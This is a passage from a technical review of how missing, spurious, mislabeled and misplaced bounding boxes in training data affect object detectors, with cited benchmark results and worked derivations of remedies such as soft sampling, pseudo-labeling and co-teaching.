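
On COCO, at least 70% of the lost accuracy comes from having fewer positives, so the ideal case, where wrong background examples do no harm, is nearly right. On Pascal VOC, those examples cause about half of the loss. Pascal VOC is much smaller, so chance differences in which objects lack boxes probably average out less well.

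The ranking can still break down when nearly all of a class's boxes are missing. Niitani and colleagues also used Open Images V4, where annotators checked each image for only about 7 of 500 classes. Of the images with a labeled person, only 1% also have a labeled ear. An ordinary detector reached an AP of 17.5 for ears. When Niitani and colleagues stopped it from treating regions inside a person's box as "not an ear", unless annotators had checked that image for ears, its AP rose to 62.6. With so many boxes missing, real ears score so low that they are hard to tell from background. Labeled ears may also come mostly from close-up portraits, in which case the boxes aren't missing at random.

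### Focal loss under test

*Effect of Label Noise on Robustness of Deep Neural Network Object Detectors* (Adhikari, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2021) compared focal loss with cross-entropy when boxes were removed during training. Focal loss was more sensitive to the removal, as expected from the weights above. But raising γ made it more robust, and with well-chosen settings the detectors tolerated up to 50% missing boxes.

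The result for γ is puzzling, since a higher γ further increases the weight of an unlabeled pedestrian relative to the road. A possible explanation is that when missing boxes have pulled the score for pedestrians below 0.5, a higher γ also increases the weight of labeled pedestrians relative to unlabeled ones, which pushes the score back towards 0.5 more strongly. At a score of 0.4 and γ = 2, for example, a labeled pedestrian has a weight of 0.36 and an unlabeled one a weight of 0.16.

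In *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained detectors on Pascal VOC with some of the boxes deleted. The AP50 of RetinaNet with focal loss fell from 76.8 to 71.6 with 21% of the boxes deleted, to 67.4 with 39% and to 59.8 with 65%. Faster R-CNN with hard example mining lost less at the first two rates, falling from 77.8 to 75.1 and 71.7, but it dropped to 59.7 with 65% deleted. Sampling may protect a two-stage detector at moderate rates, and hard example mining may hurt it at high ones, but the paper did not test Faster R-CNN without the mining, so the cause remains uncertain.

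### Why one percentage gives several curves

Suri, Rambhatla and colleagues (2022) found in *SparseDet* that earlier research had deleted boxes in at least five different ways. They trained their own method, a Faster R-CNN adapted to missing boxes, under each one. With complete labels, the reference detector's COCO AP was 40.9.

| Rule for deleting COCO boxes | AP at 30% | AP at 50% | AP at 70% |
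|---|---|---|---|
| A share of each class's boxes, across the whole dataset | 38.2 | 35.9 | 32.7 |
| All boxes of a share of the classes in each image | 39.8 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| A share of the boxes in each image, keeping at least one | 39.6 | 37.2 | 35.5 |

At a nominal 70%, the loss is between 5.4 and 8.2 points depending on the rule, mainly because the rules delete different numbers of boxes. A rule that keeps at least one box in every image deletes nothing from an image with a single object. On Pascal VOC, where many images have one object, Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed "half" of the boxes in each image but deleted only 39% overall. The first rule in the table can delete every box in an image, and Suri and colleagues note that it leaves significantly more unlabeled data than the others.

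A safeguard that exempts some images from deletion also changes which objects lose their boxes. Wu and colleagues deleted a full 50% of all boxes but none from images with a single object, so images with multiple objects must have lost more than half of theirs overall.

The rules also differ in how many scenes keep a labeled example of a class. If each photograph shows four parked cars and every box independently has a 50% chance of deletion, 94% of the photographs keep at least one labeled car. If the four boxes in a photograph are kept or deleted together, only half of the photographs do, and the detector sees labeled cars in fewer settings. However, the second and third rows of the table are nearly equal, so this difference seems to matter little for the method of Suri and colleagues.

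### Giving uncertain background less weight

The simplest remedies leave the labels alone and reduce the influence of background that might contain an object. Wu and colleagues' method, soft sampling, uses the overlap o between a background proposal and the nearest labeled box. A proposal that partly overlaps a labeled car is probably a badly framed view of that car, so it is a trustworthy negative. One far from every box could be an unlabeled object. Its weight in training is

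0.25 + 0.75 exp(−50 exp(−20o)).

Soft sampling weights each background region by its overlap with the labeled boxes. The weight is about 0.25 for overlaps up to 0.1, 0.55 at 0.2 and 0.91 at 0.3. On Pascal VOC, soft sampling recovered 1.5, 2.2 and 4.4 points at the three deletion rates, or 59% to 81% of the accuracy lost by treating unlabeled objects as background. It can't recover the accuracy lost from having fewer positive examples.

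Dropping the distant background worked less well, with an AP50 of 74.7 at 30% deletion, two points below the untreated detector. Without that background, a bottle that resembles a pedestrian but is far from any labeled box would never serve as a negative example, so the detector would not learn to reject it.

Niitani and colleagues tried soft sampling on COCO with several learning rates and got slightly lower scores than without it. They suspect that it gives too little weight to too much of the real background. It also could have helped only a little, since treating unlabeled objects as background lowered scores by at most 1.7 points in their experiment.

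Background recalibration loss, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, also uses the detector's own predictions. It treats every anchor with an overlap below 0.1 as uncertain and gives it a tenth of the normal weight. If the network predicts that an uncertain anchor is more likely to be background than an object, the method keeps the usual background loss. Otherwise, it uses the loss for a positive, as if the missing label were there.

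With 65% of the Pascal VOC boxes deleted, this method raised RetinaNet's AP50 from 59.8 to 66.2. Most of the gain came from the lower weight, since switching the labels at full weight added only one point. On the complete Pascal VOC labels, the method lowered AP50 from 76.8 to 75.3.

### Filling the gaps with predicted boxes

A detector can also search its own training images for the missing objects. Its confident predictions are called pseudo-labels. Niitani and colleagues trained a first detector on the incomplete labels and ran it on the training images. They discarded predictions that matched an existing box, along with those that scored below a threshold, which they set for each class so that at least half of the predictions were correct. They then trained a second detector from scratch, ignoring the regions that the remaining predictions covered.

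This recovered 0.8, 1.1 and 1.7 points on COCO, as much as the detector that ignored the true deleted boxes. Using the most confident predictions as positives was less effective, because there are so few positives that a handful of false ones does noticeable harm. At the 30% rate, it gave an AP of 34.6 instead of 35.0.

Later methods update the pseudo-labels during training. *Calibrated Teacher for Sparsely Annotated Object Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of a detector. The "student" learns from the labels, and the "teacher" is a running average of the student's recent weights. The teacher predicts boxes on a lightly altered version of each training image. If a predicted box lies away from the existing boxes and scores above a threshold, the method adds it to the labels. The student then trains on a more heavily altered version of the image.

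The pseudo-label threshold is hard to choose. In trials with RetinaNet, low thresholds worked best early in training, but by the end the lowest one gave worse results than training without pseudo-labels. The score-scaling result also implies that with 30% of the boxes missing, even a perfect detector trained with cross-entropy would score its objects at about 0.7, so a higher threshold would reject all of them.

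Wang and colleagues convert the teacher's scores into estimates of how often a prediction is correct, so that one threshold works for different detectors and throughout training. They fit the conversion on predictions that overlap existing boxes, because a correct prediction on an unlabeled object would look like a mistake. The teacher still misses some objects, so they also reduce the weight of background far from any labeled box.

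SparseDet relies on the robustness of the first stage. After a warm-up period, it finds proposals that the first stage gives an object score above 0.8 but that overlap no labeled box by 0.2 or more. It excludes these regions from the background examples and trains the network to produce similar internal features for each one in the original image and in an altered copy, which requires no label. It also adds detections with scores above 0.9 to the labels.

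| Remedy | Test | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft sampling | Pascal VOC, 50% deleted, AP50 | 69.1 | 73.5 |
| Soft sampling | COCO, 50% deleted, AP | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| Background recalibration | Pascal VOC, 65% deleted, AP50 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Background recalibration | COCO, 50% deleted, AP | 23.7 | 32.7 |
| Ignoring pseudo-labeled regions | COCO, 50% deleted, AP | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| SparseDet | Pascal VOC, 50% deleted, COCO-style AP | 41.8 | 46.0 |

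The largest gain, nine points on COCO, was measured against an unusually weak baseline of 23.7 AP. RetinaNet normally reaches 37 to 39 AP on complete labels, so this drop is far steeper than the one Niitani and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN. The same remedy gained 10.2 points at AP50 but only 4.8 at AP75, which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of nine.

Of SparseDet's 4.2-point gain, 2.6 points came from generating one shared set of proposals from the original and altered images. That change might also help a detector trained on complete labels.

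Pseudo-labels become unreliable when most boxes are missing. Suri and colleagues tested Co-mining, an earlier method in which two views of an image supply pseudo-labels for each other. With 70% of the COCO boxes deleted by class within each image, Co-mining reached an AP of 24.8 and SparseDet reached 35.3. Niitani and colleagues trained a detector with a smaller network and no remedy for missing boxes, and it scored 27.3 under nearly the same deletion rule. The training setups differ, but the comparison with Co-mining suggests that a remedy that helps when 30% of boxes are missing can do harm when 70% are missing.

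*S²Teacher* (2025) applies these ideas to a harder setting, training on the aerial images of DOTA with only 10% of the boxes kept. In its example images, a detector trained without the paper's method finds no aircraft, while one trained with it finds all of them with confidence of at least 0.65. The paper attributes the failure to confusion between object and background features. Score scaling is another possible explanation, since with 90% of boxes missing (p = 0.9), even an unmistakable aircraft would score about 0.1, below most display thresholds.

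*MonoSAOD* (2026) addresses 3D object detection from a single camera, where a high class score is weak evidence that the estimated distance is right. It selects pseudo-labels by their similarity to typical features of the class and by the uncertainty of their depth. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) notes that most earlier remedies restore missing objects of the listed classes but still train the detector to treat objects of all other classes as background.

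### Boxes that were missing from the start

All these experiments delete boxes from datasets that were already incomplete. When Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated COCO's validation images, the number of labeled objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Some of the increase comes from dense groups that COCO covers with one "crowd" box. The number of labeled carrots, for instance, rose from 371 to 2,039.

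If 13.1% of the objects in the training images already lacked a box before any were deleted, Niitani and colleagues' deletion rates of 30%, 50% and 70% leave 39%, 57% and 74% of objects without a box. The "clean" scores are then already 13% too low, but deleting a fraction p of the boxes still multiplies them by 1 − p.

The measured curves don't include the effect of boxes already missing from the original annotations, which is probably small if the gaps are random. Niitani and colleagues' detector lost about 0.8 points for each 10% of the boxes deleted up to 30%, and 2.2 points per 10% between 50% and 70%. At the lower rate, the original gaps would lower COCO detectors' scores by about one point.

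The boxes that annotators miss are less random than the ones deleted in experiments. Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on both the original and the new labels of Pascal VOC and KITTI. The original annotators had missed 18.6% of the visible objects in Pascal VOC, but training on the new labels raised AP by 0.3 to 1.8 points when the test also used new labels. In KITTI they had missed 41.5%, and the gain was 28 to 34 points. By comparison, randomly deleting half of KITTI's boxes had lowered AP by only 18%, or about 11 points.

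KITTI's annotators left entire regions unlabeled, and most of the objects they missed are small or hard to identify. Of the 22,710 missed objects, only 961 are both clear and at least 40 pixels tall. If distant cars almost never have boxes, only their scores fall sharply, so the ranking of detections is not preserved. Some of the 28 to 34 points must have other causes, since the new annotations also moved boxes and changed classes.

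## Spurious boxes and wrong class labels

A class flip combines a missing box with a spurious one. An annotator who labels a bus "truck" has left out the "bus" box and added a "truck" box in the same place. This fits the results on COCO, where Ryoo and colleagues lost 2.4 AP points to flips at a rate of 20%, close to their combined losses from missing and spurious boxes, 2.2 points. The match may be partly luck, since a random box usually lands on background, while a flipped label is always on an object. Spurious boxes and flips both do the most harm when the same wrong label repeatedly appears on similar-looking things.

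### What an extra box adds to the loss

The classification loss is a sum over positives plus a sum over background candidates, and a spurious box moves a few candidates from the background sum to the positive one. If the network gives a patch of empty road a "person" score of 0.01, the patch adds 0.01 to the loss as background but 4.6 as a positive inside a spurious "person" box. The box also gives the box-regression loss a target whose four edges match nothing visible in the image. In some detectors, it corrupts a third loss term as well, for "objectness", a separate score for whether a region contains any object. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of YOLOv5, a one-stage detector, as a weighted sum of box regression, classification and objectness.

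The slope of the loss determines how training changes the network's weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Loss Decay based Robust Oriented Object Detection on Remote Sensing Images*, write the slope of cross-entropy as the predicted probability minus the label. When the predicted "person" score is 0.01, the mislabeled patch raises it with a weight of 0.99, while each similar patch of background road lowers it with a weight of 0.01. One spurious patch among 99 such background patches can therefore hold the score at 0.01 but no higher, which is the result given by the label-frequency principle.

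### Random boxes

Spurious boxes placed at random do much less harm than missing boxes. Bernhard and Schubert (2022), in *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations*, tested this on NWPU VHR-10, a set of 800 aerial images with ten classes such as airplanes, ships and tennis courts. They added about five boxes to each training image, with random positions, classes and side lengths (16 to 196 pixels). This doubled the number of boxes from 2,557 to 5,117, but the AP50 of Faster R-CNN fell only from 94.2 to 94.0. Deleting half of the original boxes instead lowered it to 85.2.

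A rough calculation shows why the extra boxes had so little effect. The second stage of Faster R-CNN trains on about three background regions for each positive. If real and spurious boxes supply equal numbers of positives, then out of every eight training regions, one is a real object, one is a spurious box and six are correctly labeled background. One in seven of the regions without an object therefore carries a class label. These labels are spread over ten classes, so empty ground gets an "airplane" score of about 0.014. Real airplanes still score close to 1, so the ranking hardly changes.

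Bernhard and Schubert conclude that spurious boxes have marginal effects and leave them out of the rest of their work. They report a single run for each of the two scores. When they ran ordinary training three times on Pascal VOC with jittered boxes, the scores had standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.8 at the two jitter levels, so a change of 0.2 could easily be chance. A tennis court is also easy to tell from a field, and AP50 tolerates poorly placed boxes. The experiment is good evidence that random boxes do little harm in these conditions, but a stricter score or a harder dataset might show more.

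The Delft thesis suggested that extra boxes might help by acting as regularization. They resemble label smoothing, a common regularizer that takes a little weight from the labeled class and spreads it evenly over the others. On average, random boxes with random classes do this to the background. Liu and colleagues found that label smoothing raised mAP by 0.6 to 1.4 points on the aerial images of DOTA when 20% to 40% of the class labels were wrong. But label smoothing softens the labels of real objects, including the wrong ones, which random boxes don't do. Regularization should also help most when training images are scarce, yet extra boxes brought no gain on NWPU VHR-10, with its roughly 500 training images.

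Small gains from bad labels also appear elsewhere, but they seem to be due to chance. When Zhu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in their tiny-object dataset, the mAP of FCOS rose from 15.8 to 16.5. About two-thirds of the rise came from windmills, a class so rare that they call its baseline nearly random. Faster R-CNN lost 1.1 points at the same flip rate. Random spurious boxes are therefore better described as nearly harmless than as useful.

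### The same mistake, repeated

Spurious boxes, whether drawn by people or machines, are rarely random. Ryoo and colleagues report that annotators commonly label the logo on a MacBook as an apple. Suppose the logo appears in 1,250 training images and annotators box it as an apple in 1,000 of them. Because 80% of the logos are labeled as apples, the detector learns to give logos an "apple" score of about 0.8, higher than it gives many half-hidden apples. If the same 1,000 boxes were placed at random, no single kind of background would score much above zero.

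The effect on AP can be large for one class but tiny in the average over classes. Suppose a test set has 100 apples and 25 logos, and a detector finds all the apples but also labels every logo as an apple, with higher confidence. Precision rises to 100/125 at full recall, so AP for apples is 0.80 instead of 1. Averaged over 80 classes, the loss is 0.25 percentage points. If the test annotators had also boxed the logos as apples, AP would not fall at all, so a benchmark can't reveal this kind of error when its training and test labels contain the same mistakes.

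Experiments with consistent spurious boxes are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from machine-made labels, because machines tend to repeat their mistakes. In *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained Faster R-CNN on a tenth of COCO's labeled images, and it reached an AP50 of 40.5. They used it to annotate 123,000 new images, then trained another detector on those. The new detector had ten times as many training images but scored one point higher, at 41.5, compared with 54.5 for a detector trained on COCO's own labels.

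Li and colleagues also tried co-teaching, which trains two networks, or two parts of one network, side by side. Each picks the boxes with the smallest losses for the other to learn from, on the assumption that wrong labels produce large losses. With random flips and jitter at 40% each, co-teaching raised AP50 on COCO from 29.7 to 35.9. With the machine-made labels, it made almost no difference (41.5 before and 41.4 after). This would be expected if the labels repeat the same mistakes, because the loss on a mistake is small once a detector has learned it. But the weak detector also missed many objects, which may also explain the result, since co-teaching can't restore missing boxes.

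Bhaskar and colleagues had much more success with co-teaching on machine-made labels. They annotated driving scenes with OWLv2, a large model that finds objects named in a text prompt, and trained YOLOv5 on its output. Their version of co-teaching discards individual boxes instead of whole images. It raised AP50 on KITTI from 31.1 to 46.6, which means many of the harmful boxes must have had large losses. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues used the same kind of detector as annotator and student, so both had trouble with the same things. A much larger model's mistakes may follow no pattern that a small detector can pick up, so the small detector fails to learn them.

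Tools that search a dataset for wrong boxes share this weakness. The cleaning method in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* flags a box as spurious when no prediction of a trained detector matches it. It correctly flagged 82% to 93% of randomly injected spurious boxes, but a trained detector would predict an apple on the logo, so that box would pass. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports a related problem, that false predictions by the reference detector mislead its search for label errors.

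### When the right class stays on top

With class flips, it is possible to calculate how many wrong labels it takes to overturn the right one. Take K classes and flip each label with probability p. Under symmetric flips, a clearly visible bus keeps the label "bus" with probability 1 − p and gets each of the K − 1 other labels with probability p/(K − 1). By the label-frequency principle, these are also its scores. "Bus" stays on top as long as

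1 − p > p/(K − 1), or p < (K − 1)/K.

Under paired flips, one class receives all the wrong labels, so the condition becomes 1 − p > p, and p must be below one half.

| Labels flipped | Right class | Each wrong class, K = 20 | Each wrong class, K = 80 | The wrong class in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.60 |
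| 90% | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.90 |

The limit for symmetric flips is 95% with the 20 classes of Pascal VOC and 98.75% with the 80 classes of COCO. Even when 60% of the labels are wrong, the right class on COCO scores about 50 times as high as any other, because the wrong labels are spread evenly across the other 79 classes.

AP depends on how objects rank within one class, and the same limit applies there. An ambiguous object that would score s for "bus" with correct labels now scores

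s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p/(K − 1).

This is a straight line in s with slope 1 − pK/(K − 1), which is positive below the limit, so objects keep their order and AP doesn't change. If buses and trucks swap labels at rate p, the slope is 1 − 2p, and the order reverses when p exceeds one half. If buses become trucks but trucks keep their labels, AP can stay the same even when p exceeds one half and the detector's first choice for every bus is wrong. This is because buses score 1 − p for "bus" while trucks score 0, and trucks still outscore buses for "truck".

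A detector in use degrades earlier, as it does with missing boxes. If a fraction p of the labels are wrong, its score for an unmistakable bus is 1 − p, regardless of the number of classes. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it therefore reports no buses once more than half of the labels are wrong.

Experiments on image classification, where each image has one label and no boxes, support the distinction between symmetric and paired flips. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) compares noise-resistant losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The strongest earlier loss reached 80.4% accuracy with 60% symmetric flips and 79.4% with 40% paired flips. The 40% rate applied to only five of the ten classes, so the paired flips changed about 20% of all labels but did about as much damage as three times as many symmetric flips.

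Detection studies usually test either symmetric or paired label flips, not both. Ryoo and colleagues chose symmetric flips because paired ones need a new list of plausible confusions for each dataset. Real annotators are more likely to confuse similar classes, and *KαLOS finds Consensus* criticizes noise models for treating errors as uniform when human errors have structure. Results for symmetric flips may therefore understate the harm per wrong label in a real dataset. But Penquitt and colleagues found wrong class labels to be rare in COCO, and *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) assumes that annotators struggle with box edges far more often than with telling a car from a pedestrian.

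### Why accuracy falls long before the limit

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC with symmetric flips of the class labels. Its AP50 fell from 78.2 to 72.9 with 20% of the labels flipped, to 69.3 with 40% and to 62.1 with 60%. The derivation correctly predicts that the detector still works when most labels are wrong, since it keeps 79% of its AP50 with 60% flipped. But the derivation also predicts no loss below 95%, and AP50 had already fallen 5.3 points at 20%.

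Flipping a fifth of the labels leaves a fifth fewer correct examples of each class, so some of the loss would occur even if the wrong labels themselves had no effect. On COCO, deleting the same boxes causes about half as much loss as flipping their labels, although deletion also trains the detector to treat those objects as background.

The derivation also assumes unlimited data, but a detector may see only a few examples of some appearances. Suppose 40% of the labels in a training set are flipped, and the set has five photographs of a double-decker bus from behind. With paired flips, there is a 32% chance that at least three of the five are mislabeled. With 101 such photographs, the chance of a wrong majority is about 2%. Symmetric flips are much safer, because with 20 classes some wrong label outnumbers the right one among five examples only about 3% of the time. In a large dataset, most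 of this harm should therefore fall on rare classes and unusual views.

Rare classes have a further problem, because mislabeled objects from common classes can outnumber their correctly labeled ones. In a dataset with 80 classes, including 250,000 people and 200 toasters, flipping 20% of the labels symmetrically leaves 160 toasters with the right label and labels about 630 people "toaster", so most "toaster" boxes show a person. Under the label-frequency principle, toasters still get a "toaster" score of 0.8 and people get 0.0025, but the detector has to learn that difference almost perfectly. If a test set has 10 toasters and 10,000 people, and one person in a thousand scores higher than all the toasters, those 10 false positives reduce AP for toasters to 0.5. The same 10 mistakes would barely lower AP for a class with thousands of real objects.

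Zhu and colleagues' results on tiny objects only partly support this. With 40% of the labels flipped, AP under FCOS barely changed for vehicles, a frequent class, going from 24.5 to 24.2, but fell from 4.7 to 0 for swimming pools, a rare one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that flips severely harm performance on rare classes. Under Faster R-CNN, however, AP fell by 4.0 points for vehicles and 1.9 for swimming pools, and AP for swimming pools was higher at flip rates of 10% to 30% than with clean labels. Rare classes have so few test objects that their scores are noisy, which makes the predicted effect hard to measure.

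The remaining explanation is memorization, which *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) demonstrates for image classification. The paper changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to those of a partner class, below the limit of one half. After 40 passes through the data, the network reproduced at least 99.3% of the wrong labels it was tested on in CIFAR-10, and all of them in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

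Detectors seem to memorize much less. Liu and colleagues trained a two-stage detector for 36 passes on DOTA with 40% symmetric flips, then scored its predictions on the training images against the wrong labels. To their surprise, the mAP never reached 2%. If the detector had fully memorized its labels, about 40% of its output would have matched a wrong label, and the score should have been far higher. DOTA contains more than 180,000 objects, many of them small and nearly identical, so there may be little to distinguish a mislabeled car from the correctly labeled one parked beside it. Pascal VOC has fewer and larger objects, which should be easier to memorize, but Li and colleagues did not report a comparable check.

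Memorization alone would also not explain how DOTA's losses grow with the flip rate. The detector scored 74.2 with clean labels, 70.5 with 20% flipped, 70.3 with 30% and 69.0 with 40%, so over two-thirds of the loss had occurred by 20%. On HRSC2016, a dataset of fewer than 3,000 ships in four classes, more of the loss came at higher flip rates. The score was 82.1 with clean labels and 81.1, 78.6 and 72.7 at the same three rates. With four classes, the limit for symmetric flips is 75%, and the wrong labels are spread over only three classes, so a steep fall at 40% makes sense. A larger network lost less at that rate, falling from 86.8 to 80.1. All of these scores are the best from any point in training, measured on clean validation labels, and someone with only bad labels could not choose the stopping point as well.

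Liu and colleagues nevertheless found some benefit in reweighting examples late in training. Correct labels dominate the early updates because they are in the majority and are consistent with each other. After about 12 passes, as progress slowed, the method began giving less weight to the 5% to 7% of examples with the largest losses. This recovered 1.3 to 1.4 points at each flip rate, or 27% to 38% of the drop. Wrong labels therefore do some harm late in training even when the detector never learns to reproduce them.

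### Flips and jitter together

Li and colleagues also trained a detector on Pascal VOC with every combination of four flip rates and three levels of jitter. The flip rate is the share of boxes whose class labels were flipped. The jitter moves the edges of every box by up to the stated percentage of its width or height, and at 40% the moved boxes have an average IoU of 0.45 with the originals. Each cell gives the AP50 of ordinary training, then the AP50 with their proposed correction method.

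| Jitter | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 / 80.1 | 72.9 / 79.1 | 69.3 / 77.7 | 62.1 / 74.1 |
| 20% | 75.5 / 77.9 | 70.7 / 76.7 | 66.9 / 74.8 | 61.2 / 71.9 |
| 40% | 59.3 / 71.9 | 54.2 / 70.6 | 50.0 / 69.1 | 45.9 / 64.5 |

Label flips and jitter don't amplify each other under ordinary training. Flipping 60% of the labels lowers AP50 by 16.1 points without jitter and by 13.4 points with the strongest jitter. With both errors at their worst, AP50 falls by 32.3 points, less than the 35.0-point sum of the separate losses. Multiplying the shares of AP50 kept under each error gives a better prediction than adding the losses. The detector keeps 79% under the flips and 76% under the jitter, which predicts a score of 47.1, close to the measured 45.9.

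The scores have no margins of error, but Bernhard and Schubert repeated part of the experiment over three runs with different random jitter. The averages were 76.6 at the 20% level and 58.8 at the 40% level, within about a point of the ordinary scores without flips.

A method that corrects both class labels and boxes is harder to design than one that corrects only flipped labels, because a large loss can come from either a wrong class or a badly placed box. Li and colleagues give Faster R-CNN two second-stage heads, which start from different random weights and train on different samples of proposals so that they make different mistakes. After a warm-up on the raw labels, the method corrects each batch's annotations before training on it.

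It begins with the position of the box and ignores the class. The two heads classify the contents of the box, producing probability lists p₁ and p₂ that include a background probability. The method then moves the edges one step in the direction that reduces

‖p₁ − p₂‖² + 0.1.

The method relies on two different classifiers agreeing on a box that fits an object well and disagreeing on one that cuts it in half. The background term stops the box from drifting to an empty area, where both classifiers also agree. If both give background a probability above 0.9, the method deletes the box as spurious. It might delete a random rectangle on grass, but it would keep the logo labeled as an apple.

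The method then corrects the class by averaging three sets of class probabilities, one from each of the two heads and one from the existing label. Suppose a bus carries the label "truck", and the heads give "bus" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and "truck" probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20. The average is 0.50 for "bus" and 0.45 for "truck". A sharpening step raises each value to the power 2.5 and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.56 and 0.43. The detector trains on these soft labels instead of on "truck" alone. Finally, the method moves the box edges again, halfway toward the heads' box predictions for the most probable class.

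Without jitter, correction cuts the drop in score caused by 60% flips from 16.1 points to 6.0. It also raises the score on clean labels by 1.9 points, which Li and colleagues attribute mostly to the soft labels. For example, a box around a bicycle often contains part of its rider, and a soft label can reflect both. A single-head version scored only 0.2 to 0.7 points lower on flips alone, so most of the benefit there comes from mixing predictions into the labels. The second head and the box step matter more under heavy jitter. Li and colleagues tuned the method's settings on clean validation labels, which a user with only noisy data would not have.

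The flip limits explain why the method works at 60% symmetric flips and where it should stop working. If the heads start with scores equal to the label frequencies, a bus scores 0.40 for "bus" and about 0.03 for each of the 19 other classes. One round of averaging and sharpening raises the average weight on "bus" across buses from 0.40 to about 0.59. The heads then learn from better labels, and the next round corrects more of them. With 60% paired flips, the heads start at 0.40 for "bus" and 0.60 for "truck", and the same round lowers the average weight on "bus" to 0.34. The method amplifies the most common label, so it should correct paired flips when fewer than half the labels are flipped and make the labels worse when more than half are. Li and colleagues tested only symmetric flips.

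## Jittered box coordinates

When Li and colleagues raised the jitter on Pascal VOC from 20% to 40%, the drop in AP50 grew from 2.7 to 18.9 points. This sharp increase comes partly from the geometry of IoU and partly from the thresholds that determine which regions count as objects during training.

### How far a box can move

Shift a box sideways by a share s of its width and down by the same share of its height. The old and new boxes overlap on (1 − s)² of the box's area, so

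IoU = (1 − s)² / (2 − (1 − s)²).

Shifting a box by 10% of its width and height leaves an IoU of 0.81/1.19 = 0.68. A 20% shift leaves 0.64/1.36 = 0.47, below the usual matching threshold of 0.5. Resizing lowers IoU less than shifting does. A box 10% too wide and 10% too tall still has an IoU of 0.83, because it covers the whole object and only adds background, while a shifted box also cuts off part of the object.

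By the same formula, the largest diagonal shift that still counts as a match is 18% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, 7% at 0.75 and 1.3% at 0.95. If a detector's boxes gradually become less accurate, AP75 should therefore fall well before AP50.

Percentage shifts affect objects of every size equally, but pixel shifts don't:

| Side of a square object | IoU after a diagonal shift of 1 pixel | IoU after a diagonal shift of 3 pixels |
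|---|---|---|
| 13 pixels | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 32 pixels | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 96 pixels | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 300 pixels | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A three-pixel error makes a box on a 13-pixel object fail all ten of COCO's IoU thresholds, while a box on a 300-pixel bus with the same error still passes all ten.

### Wrong targets and wrong assignments

If an annotator draws the box on a parked car 20% too far to the right and 20% too low, the box-regression loss pulls the predicted edges of every positive matched to that box towards the wrong place.

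The displaced box also changes which regions count as positives. The second stage of Faster R-CNN usually treats a proposal as an object if its IoU with a training box is at least 0.5, and as background otherwise. A proposal that fits the car perfectly has an IoU of only 0.47 with the drawn box, so it becomes an example of background. Meanwhile, a proposal that matches the drawn box becomes an example of a car, although 36% of its area lies outside the car's true box. The effect on the classifier is much like that of a missing box and a spurious box together. RetinaNet is slightly more tolerant because it ignores candidates with an IoU between 0.4 and 0.5. But a diagonal shift of 25% would reduce the IoU to 0.39, and RetinaNet would then treat the perfect candidate as background too.

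The classifier can tolerate much of this jitter, since a box shifted by a fifth of a car's width still contains mostly car. *Robust Object Detection With Inaccurate Bounding Boxes* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that as the boxes in Pascal VOC were jittered more heavily, Faster R-CNN's localization precision dropped sharply while its classification accuracy stayed high.

### What averages out

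A training set contains many similar objects, each labeled with its own placement error, and the loss function determines how the detector combines these labels. Let t be the predicted position of a left edge and y the position in a label. The average of the squared loss, (t − y)², has slope 2(t − mean of y), so it is lowest when t is the mean of the labels. With the absolute loss, |t − y|, each label contributes a slope of +1 or −1, regardless of its distance from t. These slopes cancel when half of the labels lie on each side of t, so the average loss is lowest at the median.

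Take five nearly identical cars whose left edge is really at pixel 100:

| Labels for the left edge | Squared loss learns | Absolute loss learns |
|---|---|---|
| 94, 98, 100, 102, 106 | 100 | 100 |
| 98, 99, 100, 101, 142 | 108 | 100 |
| 99, 103, 105, 107, 111 | 105 | 105 |

Errors centred on zero cancel out under both the squared and the absolute loss, and the absolute loss is also little affected by a single label that is far off. Neither loss can correct the bias in the last row, where the annotators drew the edge five pixels too far in on average, so the detector learns it. Faster R-CNN uses a smooth L1 loss, which is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones, so the prediction that minimizes it lies between the mean and the median of the labels.

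Averaging divides independent errors by the square root of the number of examples. If edges are typically off by 10% of an object's width, averaging over 25 similar objects leaves an error of about 2%. This helps to explain why Ryoo and colleagues found that jittering 20% of COCO's boxes barely changed how accurately the detector placed its own boxes. With four in five boxes untouched, the median hardly moves. The averaging effect also suggests that jitter should do more harm when examples are scarce. *FMG-Det* found this on Pascal VOC, where heavy jitter brought detectors trained on only a few examples per class close to an mAP of zero.

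Large jitter can bias a detector's box predictions even when it averages zero, because the detector learns to adjust each proposal only from labels that overlap it enough. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and a proposal sits 20 pixels too far to the right. If boxes only move sideways, the proposal is a positive when the labeled box lies within 33 pixels of it. When labels are spread evenly up to 10 pixels either side of the car, all of them qualify and their average is correct, so the detector learns to move the proposal back by the full 20 pixels. When they are spread up to 40 pixels either side, only those between 13 pixels to the left and 40 to the right qualify. Their average is 13 pixels too far right, so the detector learns to correct only 7 of the 20 pixels.

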